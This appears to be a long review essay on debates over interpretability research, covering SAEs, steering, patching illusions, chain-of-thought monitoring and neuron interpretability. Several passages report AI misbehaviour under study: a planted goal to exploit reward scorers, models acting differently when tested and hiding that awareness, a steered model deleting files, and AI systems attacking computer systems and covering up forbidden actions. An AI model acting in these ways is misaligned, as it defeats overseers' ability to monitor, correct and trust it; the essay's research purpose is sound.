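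Their best example is a MATS project by Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who were using SAEs to study why models make up facts. They happened to find some components that were active when a model could recall facts about the person or thing in question, and others that were active when it could not. Steering with these components could make a model produce a made-up answer instead of "I don't know", or produce "I don't know" in response to an easy question.

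Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that many vectors could disrupt a model's answers in this way. They found the result persuasive because they had searched for these components without regard to whether the model declined to answer. The SAE's advantage was that it gave researchers the idea that a model tracks what it recognises. Once they know this, they can label examples and train an ordinary probe.

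The hidden-goal experiment by Marks and colleagues is harder to interpret. The planted goal was to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training. Three of the four teams found it, using SAEs, attempts to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or training data. The result is evidence that such access helps, but we can't use it to rank the methods, because the teams had different members and worked differently. A plain search of the training data also worked well, which makes the SAEs' success less impressive.

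A more recent case comes from the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Researchers used an elaborate tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. The researchers had not been looking for this fault, and finding the data confirmed the explanation. A direct search for mismatched languages might also have found it, but only if someone had thought to run one.

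### How interventions mislead

Much of this evidence comes from changing a model's activations and observing the effect. A large effect can still support the wrong explanation, as with the unlearning vector whose effect a random vector could match.

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda identified a subtler problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. It affects activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one run of a model into another to find where the model stores a piece of information. Suppose that one component of a model produces two numbers. The first is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is always 0, but if it were not, later layers would add twice its value to the output. The model gets its information about the concept from somewhere else.

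Copying both numbers from a run with the concept into a run without it changes (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the output stays the same. If a researcher copies only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the activation becomes (½, ½) and the output rises by 1. The patch has only switched on a pathway that the model never uses, but the result makes the direction seem to carry the concept. Researchers can check for this by patching the whole component as well. If that has a much smaller effect than patching one direction within it, the result for the direction is suspect. Patching along the difference in means, which is (1, 0) here, leaves the second number unchanged. The risk of being misled is greater for directions that researchers find by searching for a large effect.

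Comparing a vector with random ones is a common safeguard, but Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck* that it is a weak one. In *d* dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√*d* with any given vector, so random directions are almost perpendicular to the vector under test and easy to outperform. The researchers tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from flattering users. Because vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how much they disrupt the model, they adjusted every vector's strength so that it disturbed the model's answers to neutral prompts by the same amount.

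None of 320 random directions matched the vector's average effect. For a harder test, the researchers built 320 more vectors from the same pairs of examples, after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of these had a larger effect than the original, so the original failed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. But all four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the original, so they were partly copies of it, which makes this test difficult to interpret as well.

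Anthropic's control for Sonnet 4.5 used SAE vectors, which are a better comparison than arbitrary directions, but it used only ten and matched them by length. Testing steering on a model whose behaviour is already known is a more direct check. Hua and colleagues trained models to act differently when tested, and found that steering could bring out the behaviour they had trained the models to show in real use. This shows that steering can reveal hidden behaviour, but not that it did so in Sonnet 4.5.

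Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing methods with baselines, testing them on different kinds of data, and checking whether a vector contains anything other than the intended concept. They used to think that methods using a model's internals were inherently more rigorous than reading and prompting. They now believe that either kind can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove an explanation and combining evidence from several sources.

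### Will the chain of thought stay reliable?

The shutdown investigation began with the model's written reasoning. Nanda guessed in 2025 that this kind of source would stay useful for only a few more years. A model's text can omit whatever is driving its behaviour.

Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of such omissions. In the run where steering led it to delete files, the unsteered model had refused without mentioning a test. Steering against awareness of testing still changed its decision, which suggests that it had been aware of being tested without saying so in its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no good way of deciding when to trust a model's reasoning.

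Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 talks about being tested significantly more than earlier models did, so newer models do not necessarily reveal less. Its internal representations also appear to distinguish most tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. A model's remark that it suspects a test is informative, but a model that makes no such remark may still suspect one.

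DeepMind's team used Gemini's written reasoning to form an explanation, then tested it by changing the instructions and counting how often the model complied. That kind of test would still work on a model that didn't write out its reasoning. But researchers would lose an easy source of ideas about what to test, and would have more need for tools like SAEs that can provide them.

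## The case for deeper understanding and Nanda's reply

A researcher can accept that simple methods work on particular behaviours and still think the field should seek deeper understanding. Supporters of ambitious reverse-engineering doubt that succeeding at many separate tasks will ever explain how a network works. Some object to how Nanda chooses projects, and others argue that he gave up on full understanding too soon.

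### Planning for breakthroughs

Nanda's team asks researchers to consider how a project would help with AGI, whether they are especially well suited to it, and whether it will be useful within about ten years. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that asking these questions steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before working them out, and then considering only plans that would succeed within a decade.

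Ngo also complained that most of AI safety seemed to have given up on its central problem. He later clarified that he mainly meant other work, and that pragmatic interpretability was significantly more principled. But he still saw it as a step down from science, which tries to understand something fundamental about intelligence, to engineering, which tries to make models better aligned by whatever means work. He feared it might decline further into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Trying to stop models from acting differently when tested, for example, could make them safer or merely make the test results more convincing.

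Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. He thinks monitoring a model's chain of thought, for instance, could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, though perhaps no one would know this beforehand. Another respondent, apparently Nanda, agreed, and did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could greatly reduce the risk, whereas searching for a new paradigm might achieve more or waste a lot of time.

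Ngo wants to know in advance whether work will reduce risk. He thinks engineering does so only if we get lucky, and that it can easily do harm. He considers only about two parts of AI safety robustly good, and mechanistic interpretability is one of them. Shah answered that every part of the field, including the scientific parts, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, though the scientific parts are less likely to. He still expects incremental work to reduce risk substantially overall.

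Shah also found Ngo's view hard to reconcile with his odds, because Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below half. Shah believes that success in complex situations tends to follow a logistic curve. In its standard form, the chance of success is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* stands for everything that makes the situation safer. The slope of this curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 or 0.01. Someone whose estimate is near the middle should therefore expect ordinary improvements to help a lot. Shah acknowledged that this fails if people cannot tell which changes are improvements, though he thought few would believe that. Ngo comes close to believing it, since he said he was confused about whether evaluations, most governance work and training from human feedback do good or harm.

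Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also produced the AI systems people now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field put that goal aside when deep learning offered scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past.

Nanda and his colleagues concede that the most important insights may come from undirected research, but their argument is about what an additional researcher should work on. They think curiosity-driven work attracts more people than its value justifies because researchers enjoy it. They also think it is harder to recognise a great idea than to persevere with one. They describe their two-week limit as a point to decide whether to continue. A researcher can carry on if there are signs of progress, or spend another two weeks on a different approach to the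 same hard problem. Work on new architectures would need longer.

People mostly remember the curious researchers who succeeded, so Newton and Darwin don't show that this advice is wrong. But the advice depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and the team finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The argument for sending the next researcher to practical work also weakens as more groups follow the advice.

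### Complete explanation as a goal

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared on 5 December 2025, four days after the essay by Nanda's team. *AlgZoo* followed in January 2026 and presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that are still uninterpreted.

If an auditing method finds the planted goal in all of 100 test models, that score is good evidence that it can find similar goals. A researcher with a complete explanation of a model's computation could also check for kinds of goals that nobody had thought to plant, which the score doesn't cover. Ngo wants science to provide this sort of knowledge in advance.

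Toy models are valuable on this view because researchers can check whether an explanation leaves anything out. Nanda worries that the quirks of small models will not carry over to large ones, but that matters less for testing a method of explanation than for learning facts about large models. If researchers cannot fully explain 1,500 numbers, they have little reason to think the same methods will fully explain a model with 35 billion. Success on a toy model would be weaker evidence, because the method might still fail on large models.

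The fact that models this small remain unexplained could equally support Nanda's pessimism. His team lists further obstacles in large models. Networks seem to spread concepts across neurons and even layers. When researchers remove one component, others often compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Modern models also choose words partly at random, use tools and act over many turns, so there is far more to explain than a single run of the network. Researchers have designed models that are easier to interpret, but the team sees no sign that these will become cheap enough to replace frontier models.

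The team's experience with SAEs added to its doubts. An SAE's reconstruction always differs from the real activation, and larger SAEs keep capturing concepts that smaller ones missed. The researchers could reduce this error, but they did not know how small it had to be, or what reducing it by a given amount would let them do. This is one reason they want to see results on tasks, though they cannot rule out reaching full understanding with more time.

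When asked whether they are just giving up, Nanda and his colleagues answer that in a strictly technical sense they are, but that they feel great about their real goal of making AGI go well. They are comfortable with strategies that ignore the messy part of a network or bound how much it can matter. A reliable bound would largely address the ambitious researcher's worry, but researchers who simply ignore the messy part have to hope that nothing dangerous depends on it.

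### Do task scores crowd out understanding?

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that pragmatic interpretability combines the disadvantages of two approaches. Researchers do the extra work of using a model's internals, but still have to compete with people who only change prompts or training data. Projects survive if they beat these baselines, whether or not they taught anyone anything. The field could in principle score understanding and practical results separately, but yogesh expects the practical score to become the only progress that people recognise. He advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the result.

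The essay's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They built it from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation, but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The researchers warn that the first copy could describe things that are not in the activation, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description. yogesh concludes that the tool fails as an explanation and might also fail at safety, because it could invent the thoughts that researchers are trying to monitor.

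The criticism about understanding is fair, since a readable description of an activation does not show how the model produced it. The practical criticism is weaker, because AI agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model did better than the baselines when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them the tool. The agents could succeed even without the model's training data, whereas some winners of the earlier hidden-goal experiment relied on searching it. The researchers also checked their findings on Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods, which is sensible because the tool may produce false descriptions.

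Nanda answers the general worry by saying that the proxy task can itself be a prediction that tests understanding, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also requires researchers who propose a method to compare it with baselines, while those who explain a phenomenon mainly need to make nontrivial predictions. In the project on reasoning models, for example, the contribution was the explanation of what training had changed, so it mattered little whether another way of comparing the two models would have worked better.

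This removes much of the supposed trap, but two difficulties remain. The team believes that most safety-relevant contributions from studying today's models are methods, since few insights about a current model will be directly useful for a future one. Most projects would therefore still have to beat baselines. A successful prediction can also be consistent with several explanations, so a prediction is a good test of understanding only if rival explanations predict something else. The refusal direction, for example, passed its tests, but later researchers found that other directions could pass them too.

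Jack Lindsey of Anthropic takes a position between the two sides. According to Nanda's team, Lindsey's group usually starts with an interesting question and explores it with whatever methods are available. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them. Christina Lu's MATS project, which Lindsey supervised, began with the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two of trying things without a clear goal, the researchers noticed that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to represent the Assistant. They arrived at an objective task only after that, which was to test whether holding the model's activations high along this direction would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.

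Nanda and colleagues doubt that the project would have made progress if it had started from a task. They still recommend their limits for most people, because Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new frontier models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the rule depend on who is following it. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which Nanda's team uses to introduce its approach, also began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

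### Are neurons readable after all?

Much of the pessimism about full understanding goes back to the discovery that some neurons, the units in a network that each produce one number, seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If that is right, researchers have to separate these concepts before they can study the network, and SAEs are an attempt to do so.

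Cammarata, who helped discover the early examples and now works at the AI company Goodfire, believes he and others misread them. He now argues that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

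He thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses develop because its function expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

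Cammarata warns against taking the new figures too precisely. They depend on how much weight researchers give to a neuron's weak activations and on what they count as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines.

Other researchers had already begun to reconsider neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found in January that they could describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with SAE components. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published Goodfire's measurements on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They consider a neuron understandable if it has a few identifiable roles in the network's computation and a short description can predict when it will be active. The things that activate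 it may look unrelated, as long as it does the same job each time.

They first found that few neurons matter at any one time. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of the network, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role. AI agents then described each neuron they studied, and another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. That model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, because a description such as "places in the American West" would distinguish passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random text nearly as well as the correct description.

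A harder test was to remove a neuron and replace it with a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable. For example, if removing a neuron caused 100 units of damage and a perfect simulation could repair 80, a score of 73% would mean repairing about 58. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

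In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts.

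These results are good evidence that single neurons are much easier to read than researchers thought in 2023. The figures are not directly comparable, because each study defines an understandable neuron differently. The results also provide little evidence about how neurons work together. Suppose a computation passes through 20 neurons in turn, and each description is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the descriptions will all be right only 36% of the time. Real errors may cancel out or compound, so researchers have to measure the combined effect.

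That gap helps explain why one researcher calls networks clean while another finds them almost entirely mysterious. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata agrees that he has not found a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

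In October, before the two November studies appeared, Nanda said he found the essay interesting but not "a significant update" to the big picture. A companion study comes closer to what he asks for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Neurons require no extra training or labels, so for researchers who already have good descriptions of them, they could become one of the simple methods that Nanda recommends trying first.

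### Time, future models and depth

Despite the optimism about neurons, Lindsey announced ten days after the Anthropic neuron studies appeared that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The team is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

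Lindsey's reasons support Nanda on urgency, but they also make the easiest methods on Nanda's list look less dependable. If AI agents can do years of human work in months, though, a short deadline is a weaker reason to avoid an ambitious project. Cammarata wants agents to run experiments on neurons at a large scale, and agents already wrote the descriptions in the Goodfire study.

The two sides also disagree about whether partial understanding will be enough for more capable models. Nanda and colleagues expect that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will resemble today's language models, so methods that work now will still be useful. They think some problems have to wait, such as detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. They consider this problem extremely important but do not know enough about what such models will look like to study them productively.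 Someone who expects a sudden change in how AI works has more reason to invest in fundamentals. The team grants this, but doubts that anyone can predict which fundamentals will last. It suggested superposition as a lasting fundamental, but within a year Cammarata was arguing that the field had misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

It is easier to test whether researchers can reach a deep understanding at all. The 73% result is about removing individual neurons. Researchers could replace thousands of neurons at once with simulations based on their descriptions, and measure how much of its ability the model keeps. If it kept most of it, Nanda's case for pessimism would be much weaker. If the errors accumulated, neuron descriptions could still be useful for particular tasks, as SAEs have been.
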